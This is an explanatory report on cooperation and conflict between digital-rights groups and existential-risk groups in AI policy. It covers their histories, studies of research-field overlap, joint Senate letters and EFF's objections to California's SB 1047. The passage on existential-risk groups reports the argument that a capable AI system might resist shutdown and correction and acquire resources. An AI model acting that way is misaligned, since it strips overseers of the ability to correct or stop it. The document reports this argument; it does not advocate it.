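# Cooperation and separation between digital-rights and existential-risk groups in AI policy

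## Which groups work on AI policy, and what does each want?

Two kinds of advocacy organisation press governments to regulate the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Digital-rights groups defend privacy, free expression and other civil liberties in technology, and most came to AI from earlier fights over wiretapping, encryption and censorship. Existential-risk groups work on AI policy mainly to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Both lobby in Washington and Brussels, often on the same bills. A larger set of public-interest groups, made up of consumer, civil-rights, labour and democracy organisations, treats AI as one issue among many.

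These labels sort organisations by their main reason for working on AI, and are less useful for predicting an organisation's position on a particular bill.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that five American companies were working at the frontier, and that a model there today would probably not be there in a couple of months. Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable", but they have not agreed on one. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a draft federal bill of June 2026 covered frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington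 think tank, compared American state bills with foreign rules and found continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot recall copies once they have spread, so rules that rely on the developer to keep supervising the model do not work for those copies.

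Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can remove state rules without replacing them with equally strong federal ones. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned that the June 2026 draft could override state privacy rules, antidiscrimination requirements and AI safety laws.

### Digital-rights groups

Mitch Kapor, John Perry Barlow and John Gilmore founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in July 1990 in response to a series of government raids. Earlier that year, the US Secret Service was tracking a document copied from a telecom company's computer and seized computers belonging to Steve Jackson, a publisher in Austin, Texas. Jackson got them back without being charged, then discovered that the government had read and deleted his customers' emails. No existing civil-liberties organisation understood the technology well enough to take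 the case. The lawsuit produced the first ruling that email deserves at least as much protection as a telephone call. In EFF's second big case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government had forbidden a doctoral student to publish an encryption program online. The case established that written software code is speech under the First Amendment.

*Bernstein* still shapes what EFF wants from AI law. When the Trump administration imposed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic in 2026, EFF objected that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. It acknowledged that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited regulation. Guariglia, an EFF policy analyst, went further, telling Congress that companies should not need the government's permission to release new models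 and that limits on release are neither appropriate nor necessary.

EFF would rather regulate how AI is used. It says it starts by asking who uses AI, what products they use and how they use them. It therefore wants a comprehensive privacy law that covers corporate surveillance. Guariglia also asked Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, a measure the House passed by 219 votes to 199 in 2024. Guariglia's other requests were to reform Section 702, a surveillance power the National Security Agency uses to compel companies to hand over digital communications, and to secure a commitment that agencies will disclose the software flaws they find instead of keeping them for espionage.

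Access Now began in 2009, when a team of technologists helped people in Iran get back online while the government was blocking internet access during a disputed election. It still runs a 24-hour security helpline, which has handled more than 10,000 cases, and it hosts RightsCon, a large annual conference on human rights and technology. It favours AI regulation more than EFF does. Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence* urges governments and companies to adopt binding, enforceable global frameworks rooted in human rights law, and faults the EU's AI Act for loopholes that benefit industry and police.

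In June 2026 Access Now joined Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals in demanding a complete halt to the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) rejects the idea that a human reviewer makes such systems acceptable, because review at the speed these systems work can become a rubber stamp. Existential-risk groups are therefore not alone in demanding meaningful human control over machines, though the danger in this case is a military using its systems much as intended.

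The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), founded in 1994, does much of its AI work by doing research and advising officials and developers. CDT's *AI and Human Rights* covers algorithms that deny people jobs, loans or government benefits, and notes CDT's seat on a commission created under a Colorado law on discriminatory AI. In 2023 CDT opened an AI Governance Lab to work on how organisations build, use and govern AI systems.

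The main digital-rights network in Europe is European Digital Rights (EDRi). Much of its recent work has been to defend the EU's AI Act, which it already considers too weak. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) urged the European Parliament and the Council to reject a package of amendments to the Act that the EU institutions had agreed in May 2026. The package postponed safeguards for many high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. EDRi worried that companies could keep deploying AI in workplaces, policing and migration control while the people affected waited for protection.

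### Existential-risk groups

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) sets out the case for treating AI as a threat to human survival. People could before long build a machine vastly better than humans at the cognitive skills needed to take over the world. Unless developers align its goals closely with human values, it may pursue very different ones. Häggström also cites the thesis of instrumental convergence, that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. Even a system built for a harmless purpose could therefore resist correction. Häggström, a mathematician who has contributed mostly to the safety side, concedes that the claim about goals is not proven. Existential-risk groups hold that the possible loss is too large to wait for proof.

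Existential-risk groups favor very different policies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three colleagues, works through open letters, grants and lobbying in the United States and Europe. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, has a separate lobbying arm that co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill requiring developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

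PauseAI wants to halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an organiser at PauseAI US said the group welcomes people with all sorts of worries about AI so long as they accept its proposed solutions, and rejected sorting AI companies into good and bad. PauseAI relies on public protest and does not allow its members to break the law. Other campaigners have used more confrontational methods, including hunger strikes in 2025, one of which lasted a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

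Public campaigning of this sort is fairly new. For most of its history, according to Transformer, the movement played an "inside game", with its people taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Transformer credits this approach with some results, including safety-testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act, but notes that they were fragile. For example, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included a transparency regime.

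The Alliance for Secure AI still works mainly by persuading legislators. In *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Fortune, 2026), the Alliance's senior policy manager described a year of work with members of Congress and their staff, and argued for a federal law that would give developers clear obligations and agencies formal direction. Such a law would be far less restrictive than a ban on superintelligence. The Alliance presents itself as a bipartisan organisation seeking federal legislation, which makes it a borderline member of the category.

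### Public-interest groups, and groups that fit two categories

Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, is typical of the groups that fall between the digital-rights and existential-risk groups. Its AI work follows from a general suspicion of corporate power. Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America both criticised the June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, for reasons that do not depend on any view about extinction. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), Public Citizen condemned the draft for taking away states' authority while leaving oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. In *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), the Consumer Federation asked instead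 for laws that protect people's data, money, livelihoods and communities.

Still, a public-interest group may support part of a measure designed for catastrophic risk. Demand Progress' letter *AI Preemption* (2026) opposed the same draft but singled out its proposal to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write rules on audits. The letter argued that Congress should consider that proposal without the preemption. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, reached a similar verdict in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), which rated the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

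Several organisations belong in two categories. The ACLU is a general civil-rights organisation with a large technology practice, so it is both a public-interest group and, on surveillance, a digital-rights group. Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020 as a youth campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, a classic algorithmic-bias issue. Four years later, Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 alongside the CAIS lobbying arm. Any count of cooperation between "the two sides" therefore depends on how Encode is classified.

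### Advocacy groups and research fields

Writers often treat the advocacy groups as extensions of two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics, as Häggström describes it, focuses on problems that today's AI causes or worsens, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. AI safety focuses on keeping very capable systems under human control. Häggström thinks the two fields differ mostly in emphasis, and others have stressed the continuities between them, which have become more obvious with large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

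Researchers usually need some agreement about which questions matter and what would count as an answer before they can work together. Advocates need to agree on a clause in a current bill, and may do so for very different reasons. Studies have measured how separate the two research fields are, but advocacy groups could still sign many joint letters. Researchers in the two fields could also be on good terms while the advocacy groups compete for senators' time.

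The organisations also have different histories from the fields. EFF and CDT defended civil liberties online long before AI ethics became a recognised field. EFF's opposition to limits on model release comes from encryption litigation in the 1990s, and an AI ethicist worried about biased or unsafe products could easily reject that position. Advocacy groups also answer to members, donors and coalition partners in a way that people writing a journal article do not.

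Some organisations do both research and advocacy. CAIS does research, and its separate arm lobbies. The AI Now Institute, a research institute known for its work on the social effects of AI, joined Access Now and several trade unions in signing a letter against the Great American AI Act. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, published the letter. Evidence about researchers is therefore a useful hint about advocates, but it needs checking against what the organisations themselves did.

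### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People usually describe the dispute as "near-term versus long-term", meaning that one side cares about AI's current problems and the other about its future ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that this description mixes up four separate matters, each of them a spectrum.

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
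- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further ahead.
- Certainty: whether to favour well-understood problems or accept speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider harms at every scale or give priority to the largest.

People often confuse the timing of AI capabilities with the timing of their impacts, but a crude system can have very long-lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples include injustices from today's algorithms that turn into irreversible inequality, and products that rely on large amounts of data and gradually change what people expect of privacy. Dividing all research into "current AI, current harm" and "future AI, future harm" leaves no place for such questions, which Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest is roughly why researchers neglected them.

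The shorthand also leads people to talk past one another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the important disagreement was over whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything. The labels also obscure moral differences, such as whether people alive now, or the worst-off, have a special claim on our efforts.

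Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote about researchers, but their scheme also works for advocacy groups. The table applies it to EFF and PauseAI, with each group's placement inferred from its public positions.

| Dimension | EFF | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Mostly current systems, including today's frontier models | Mostly systems beyond today's, above all AGI |
| Impacts | Immediate harms such as surveillance, and legal precedents that last for decades | A catastrophe that some supporters expect within years and that could be permanent |
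| Certainty | Mostly documented practices, such as government purchases of personal data | A scenario without precedent, supported by argument and partial evidence |
| Extremity | Harms at every scale, from one person's privacy to a whole population's | Priority to dangers that threaten everyone |

EFF and PauseAI are far apart on capabilities, certainty and extremity, but they are hard to separate on impacts, the dimension that "near-term" and "long-term" seem to describe. EFF still argues from a case it brought in the 1990s and thinks about what today's rulings will permit decades from now, while PauseAI's supporters may think they have only a few years. Häggström wants to drop both terms because he finds it confusing to call an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

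Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that more exact language would reduce hostility and create chances to collaborate. They did not test this, and more exact language could have the opposite effect if two organisations discover that they disagree about more than they had thought.

### From early quarrels to the 2023 open letters

The quarrel began among researchers and technologists. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the extinction argument to a wide audience, and the replies were often dismissive. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called it a distraction from AI's real problems. By 2018 Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, had described two factions, "presentists" and "futurists", and proposed ways to reconcile them. Stephen Cave and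 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made a similar attempt the following year. Neither attempt succeeded. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on AI safety, told an audience in Texas that the ethics and safety communities despised each other. Häggström thinks the remark was exaggerated but held more truth than one might wish.

ChatGPT appeared a couple of weeks after Aaronson's talk, and a dispute among specialists became public. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose the pause if the companies did not agree quickly. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the early signatories. Many of the letter's proposed policies, such as independent audits, labelling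 of AI-generated content, and liability for harm caused by AI, would have suited a consumer group, but the letter is usually remembered as a warning about runaway machines.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for a critical paper on large language models, answered FLI within days. They objected that it had focused on hypothetical dangers and overlooked the harm companies were already doing, and they asked for transparency and accountability now.

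CAIS followed in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After the two letters, there was a surge of complaints that talk of doomsday was drawing attention away from present harms. Häggström notes that some critics suspected the talk was meant only to distract.

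## How much do the two groups work together?

Existential-risk groups and public-interest groups now sign letters to Congress together. Much less evidence shows existential-risk groups working with the best-known digital-rights groups. No known study has directly examined relations between the organisations, and most of the available data cover researchers instead. Two studies estimate the size of the split that Aaronson described in 2022, one by counting who writes papers with whom and the other by checking whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both report a wide gap, but the underlying data show a smaller one than their headline figures suggest.

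### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped which researchers had written papers together. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences. Most of the conferences cover general AI and language research, and three cover ethics, fairness or security. They left out preprints, partly because many later appear at conferences and would have been counted twice.

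To find the relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". Searching for these terms narrowed the collection to 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

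The study scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety keywords. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1 and counts as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords scores 0 and counts as pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. The study scored authors the same way, using all of an author's papers together. It then dropped everyone with a single paper, which left a network of 4,564 authors linked to their co-authors.

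Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of the ties in this network joined people from the same field. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors leading from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors carried 88.1% of those chains. (The abstract credits 5% of papers with this role, but the results are for authors.)

Any network of co-authors has clusters and hubs, so these percentages mean little without a comparison. Roytburg and Miller therefore generated 1,000 artificial networks from each of two null models, which show what to expect if the division between the fields made no difference.

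- The label-shuffle model keeps every tie between authors but hands out the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. If the real network has more same-field ties than the shuffled ones, authors pair up by field more often than chance would produce.
- The rewiring model keeps each author's number of co-authors but picks those co-authors at random. It shows how much of a result comes simply from some people having far more co-authors than others.

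The share of same-field ties was significantly higher than in either model. The finding about well-connected authors is less impressive, because prolific authors link almost any two sets of researchers. The top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains with shuffled labels and 77.0% after rewiring. The difference between 86.4% and the observed 88.1% is statistically significant but small.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the fields is extremely fragile because it weakens so fast once the best-connected authors drop out, but their own comparison is evidence against this. After they removed 200 of these authors, the top 5% carried 50.8% of the chains in the real network, 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% after rewiring, so the real network lost less than either artificial one. Other results better support the importance of a few individuals. Without the 400 best-connected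 authors, the share of same-field ties rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so prolific authors do seem to supply more than their share of the contact between fields.

### The authors who work in both fields

A bigger problem is how to count people who belong to both fields. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics, and 2,328, or 51%, were mixed. Yet Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field. It is hard to see how those authors, who make up less than half the network, could account for more than four-fifths of its ties.

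The other percentages they published suggest an explanation. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties were with other ethics authors. If there were 100 ties between safety and ethics authors, those percentages would imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. Same-field ties would then make up 491 of the 591 ties, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure. The same calculation also reproduces the published totals after 100, 200 and 300 authors are removed.

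This calculation doesn't count ties to mixed authors separately, so the 83.1% either omits those authors or assigns each of them to one side. If it omits them, the figure covers only ties between specialists. Specialists do show a strong preference for their own field, since random pairing of 1,233 safety and 1,003 ethics authors would give only about 50% same-field ties. If it assigns mixed authors to a side, many of the "same-field" ties involve people who have worked on both subjects. Either way, the figure doesn't support the claim that four in five collaborations in the whole network are between people who work in only one field.

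The 51% figure also has a weakness, because one keyword from each list is enough to count an author as mixed. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which are ordinary words in machine-learning abstracts, so an ethics researcher who validated a fairness measure could count as mixed without having read a paper on loss of control. Only 9.5% of the papers are mixed. However, some authors count as mixed because they wrote one purely safety paper and one purely ethics paper, and these authors did work in both fields.

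Distances in the co-authorship network are also ambiguous. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But the share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, while for pairs of safety researchers it was 23.6%. By seven steps, the remaining gap between cross-field and within-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

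The study therefore gives good evidence that specialists prefer to write with others in their own field. Its description of the two fields as "deeply insular" is much harder to defend, because half of the repeat authors may belong to both. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, and that people can influence each other without co-writing papers.

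### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers to see what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. The 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection, with added work by 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

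Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers can respond to the tension between the fields:

- radical confrontation, which means trying to discredit the other side;
- disengagement, which means refusing to take up the substance of the dispute;
- compartmentalized coexistence, in which each side acknowledges the other but keeps to its own agenda; and
- critical bridging, in which researchers spell out their disagreements while looking for problems they can work on together.

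The papers were sorted using two scales from 1 to 4. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper addresses the other field. A paper scores 1 if it never does, 2 if it cites the field in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major theme, and 4 if they are the main topic. The integration scale measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within its own field's framing or treats the other field purely as an opponent, 2 if it includes topics from both fields without much connection, 3 if it argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint framework.

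A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers, using the full text where available. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high. Each combination corresponds to one of the four modes. They left out 19 papers without an accessible full text.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 papers |
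| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Attempts at bridging were nearly twice as common as confrontations, at 59 to 32. Ethics papers accounted for 26 of the confrontations, while safety papers accounted for 38 of the attempts at bridging. These differences between the fields are statistically significant, though they concern a tiny fraction of the literature.

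The scores are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including every paper the model had initially placed in one of the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures are a less independent check. They also checked only 100 papers in the very large disengagement group, so they may have missed some bridging papers.

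### Refusal or specialisation?

A paper counts as disengaged if it has two low scores, whatever the reason for them, so the 95.4% figure doesn't show that nearly all researchers are snubbing the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh encourage that reading by defining disengagement as a "deliberate refusal", but their scales don't measure intent. Many papers never refer to the other field at all (75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers). Someone who writes about making an image classifier resistant to tampering may have no view on AI ethics, or may admire it, and have no reason to mention it.

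Researchers seem to discuss the other field mostly when their subject leads them to it, which would explain much of the silence between the two. About 20% of the disengaged papers, but none of the bridging or confrontation papers, dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, a technical subject with little direct bearing on the dispute. Around a third of the confrontation papers and a similar share of the bridging papers discussed moral reasoning or how to teach human preferences to a model, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers.

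Some of this lack of engagement is probably still a missed opportunity. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the disengaged papers by topic, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. Researchers in both fields worry about misleading benchmarks and opaque models, for instance. Even if nobody is refusing to cooperate, a researcher who ignores the other field's results on a shared problem may waste time rediscovering them.

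A fairer test would count how many papers, among only those on shared problems, omit relevant work from the other side. It would also compare the result with two neighbouring fields that are not in dispute. If 90% of papers in those fields also omitted the other field's work, then 95.4% would be unremarkable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer no such baseline. They found that the texts of the two fields have grown more alike over time, with safety papers moving closer to ethics papers, but they caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same.

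They also do not assume that bridging is always the right answer. They argue that separate lines of inquiry can preserve useful diversity, and that confrontation can expose assumptions that a polite joint project would leave unchallenged. A low rate of contact therefore does not necessarily indicate a problem.

### The September 2026 letter to the Senate

The most useful recent evidence about the advocacy groups is a letter to the Senate. In mid-September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill on the gravest risks from AI. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Part of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

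On September 16, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about the bill. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also told senators that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports and Common Cause thus signed on to the central claim of the existential-risk groups as well as to their policy requests. An organisation may sign a letter without agreeing with every sentence, but this claim was prominent in the text.

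The table sorts the organisations by their main reason for working on AI, as far as their public work reveals it.

| Category | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Existential-risk groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
| Existential-risk groups on a broad definition | The Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Humans in Control |
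| Digital-rights groups on a broad definition | Demand Progress Action, Public Knowledge |
| Public-interest groups | Common Cause, CommonDefense.us, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Design It For Us, Economic Security Project Action, Institute for Family Studies, Issue One, Public Citizen, The Tech Oversight Project |

The public-interest row includes both a conservative research group, the Institute for Family Studies, and a progressive veterans' organisation, CommonDefense.us. Most of the individual signatories were from the existential-risk side. They included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with extinction from AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, also signed.

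The six organisations in the middle rows are hard to classify. Encode began with algorithmic bias and later took up catastrophic risk. The Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobby for AI legislation, but extinction is not their sole concern. Humans in Control is in the table's second row mainly because of its name. Public Knowledge is a digital-rights group by mission, since it defends free expression and an open internet, but much of its work on competition and communications policy would suit a consumer organisation. Demand Progress has campaigned against government surveillance for years, but it also works on many other causes.

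These choices determine whether the letter counts as cooperation between the two groups. On the strictest definitions, the signatories comprise four existential-risk groups, 16 public-interest groups and no digital-rights groups. On the broadest, which reclassify all six doubtful cases, there are eight existential-risk groups, ten public-interest groups and two digital-rights groups. If a researcher built a network like Roytburg and Miller's, with a tie between every two signatories, the letter would add no ties between existential-risk and digital-rights groups on the strictest definitions and 16 on the broadest. If only Public Knowledge counted as a digital-rights group, it would add between four and eight.

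However the organisations are classified, many existential-risk and public-interest groups signed together. At least ten of the 20 organisations had already signed a February 2026 letter against preemption, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They included the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Issue One. This overlap suggests a working coalition, or at least a shared channel for circulating letters.

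However, groups can sign the same letter with little contact. An organiser can circulate a finished text, and a policy director can approve it in a few minutes without speaking to the other signatories. Drafting a letter together requires more contact. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall an example from June 2023, when they and Encode, then called Encode Justice, wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer. They objected to his plan to brief senators on AI in off-the-record meetings and asked for public hearings, but Schumer went on to hold nine closed-door forums. Rotenberg had testified to Congress on encryption and online privacy, so the letter looks like contact between a digital-rights campaigner and a future ally of the existential-risk groups.

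### Why a missing signature proves little

EFF, the ACLU, CDT and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, did not sign the September letter. The absence of these leading digital-rights groups does not prove that they refused to stand beside people who warn about extinction. The organisers may not have approached them, or the groups may have run out of time or objected to a single clause.

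Of the four, EFF had the clearest reason to disagree with the letter. The signatories wanted mandatory government standards and more examination of models before deployment, but Guariglia had testified against requiring permission to release a model. Richman (2026), in *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*, summarised the testimony's main point as a warning that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights. An organisation that sees government as a leading source of danger from AI might well hesitate to give it more authority over AI developers. This is an inference from EFF's general position, and EFF may never have seen the letter.

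The ACLU was busy with a different AI provision in the Senate. On September 15, the day before the letter, the ACLU (2026) urged senators to remove from the Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill, a section that would let companies seek waivers from financial regulations for AI test projects. Its senior policy counsel on AI, Jina John, pointed out that AI leaders were warning of catastrophic risks at the time. The ACLU was thus willing to use such warnings in its own lobbying, so it does not seem embarrassed by the subject. JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026) reported that 78 civil-rights, labour, consumer and other organisations had written to the same two Senate leaders about the provision on July 31.

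EPIC agreed with at least one of the letter's requests, that states remain free to pass stronger rules. It had spent the year fighting federal attempts to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC may have disliked another part of the letter, or it may just as well have preferred to make the argument in its own name.

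The letter briefly mentions further safety requirements for children's chatbots as one of the measures that deserve Congress's attention. This might explain CDT's absence, though there is no evidence that it does. Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* reported that CDT had written to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee in August to raise concerns about several child-safety bills, including one on chatbots. CDT warned that proposals encouraging age verification could undermine privacy and constitutional rights.

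Groups can also add their names to a joint letter after it is sent. In spring 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, and three partners sent Congress a letter about protecting workers in AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed after the letter had reached Congress, according to a note on the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). A first-day count of signatures would have missed the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk group, supporting a campaign on workers' rights. Early counts may also be incomplete for other joint letters, including those against preemption and an April 2025 letter about Europe's AI code.

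### What nobody has measured

No known interview study, survey or network analysis examines contact between digital-rights and existential-risk groups. Two papers come closest. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how three camps describe AI's future by analysing one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's social harms. This comparison can show how the camps' arguments differ, but not whether their members talk to each other. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) draws on anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats, but it covers political action by people who work in AI and appeared well before the 2023 open letters.

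Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that their own methods are not enough to understand the AI safety and AI ethics communities, which they say would take sociological and anthropological fieldwork. Scholars have begun such work on AI safety, they say, but have done little of it on AI ethics. Even this fieldwork would be only indirect evidence about lobbying organisations, which are separate from both communities.

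Part of the missing research would be fairly easy. Someone could collect several years of joint letters, classify the signatories in more than one way, and use null models like Roytburg and Miller's to test whether the two groups sign together less often than chance would predict. Organisations that sign everything would need special care because they would create ties to almost everyone. Interviews would be slower but more revealing, since policy staff could say which letters they had declined and why, and whether they share drafts or intelligence about a bill with organisations they would never join in public. Private cooperation leaves no signatures, so the public record could understate contact between the groups as easily as overstate it.

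## Where do their policy demands conflict, and where do they agree?

The fullest written record of disagreement between the two groups concerns SB 1047, the California bill that the CAIS lobbying arm and Encode co-sponsored in 2024. On March 26 of that year, EFF (2024) wrote to the state Senate's Judiciary Committee with a position of "support if amended", but the amendment it wanted was drastic. EFF asked legislators to concentrate on one part of the bill, a public computing cluster, and objected to much of the safety regime that the existential-risk groups were trying to create.

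### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for AI models more powerful than any that then existed. The March version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models that could match their performance, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The leading models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations.

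Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of similar severity.

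A developer that could rule all this out would certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Any other developer would have to protect the model from theft and misuse, follow a written safety protocol and remain able to shut the model down. It could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill would also place duties on companies that rent out computing power and set up the public cluster, CalCompute, to give researchers, startups and community groups computing they could not otherwise afford.

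### EFF's objections and the sponsors' answers

Business groups were the bill's main opponents, so Wiener and the co-sponsors mostly responded to their objections. EFF raised several of the same objections.

EFF's first complaint was that the bill was vague. Developers would have to report a model's "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". EFF also asked who would decide whether an unlisted threat was as severe as the listed ones, and by what measure. It feared that only the richest companies could afford to work out what the law required. Responding to similar criticism, Wiener said some of the language was deliberately open-ended because nobody could yet fully specify the right safety practices. The Senate Judiciary Committee staff thought the criticism had some merit, and Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

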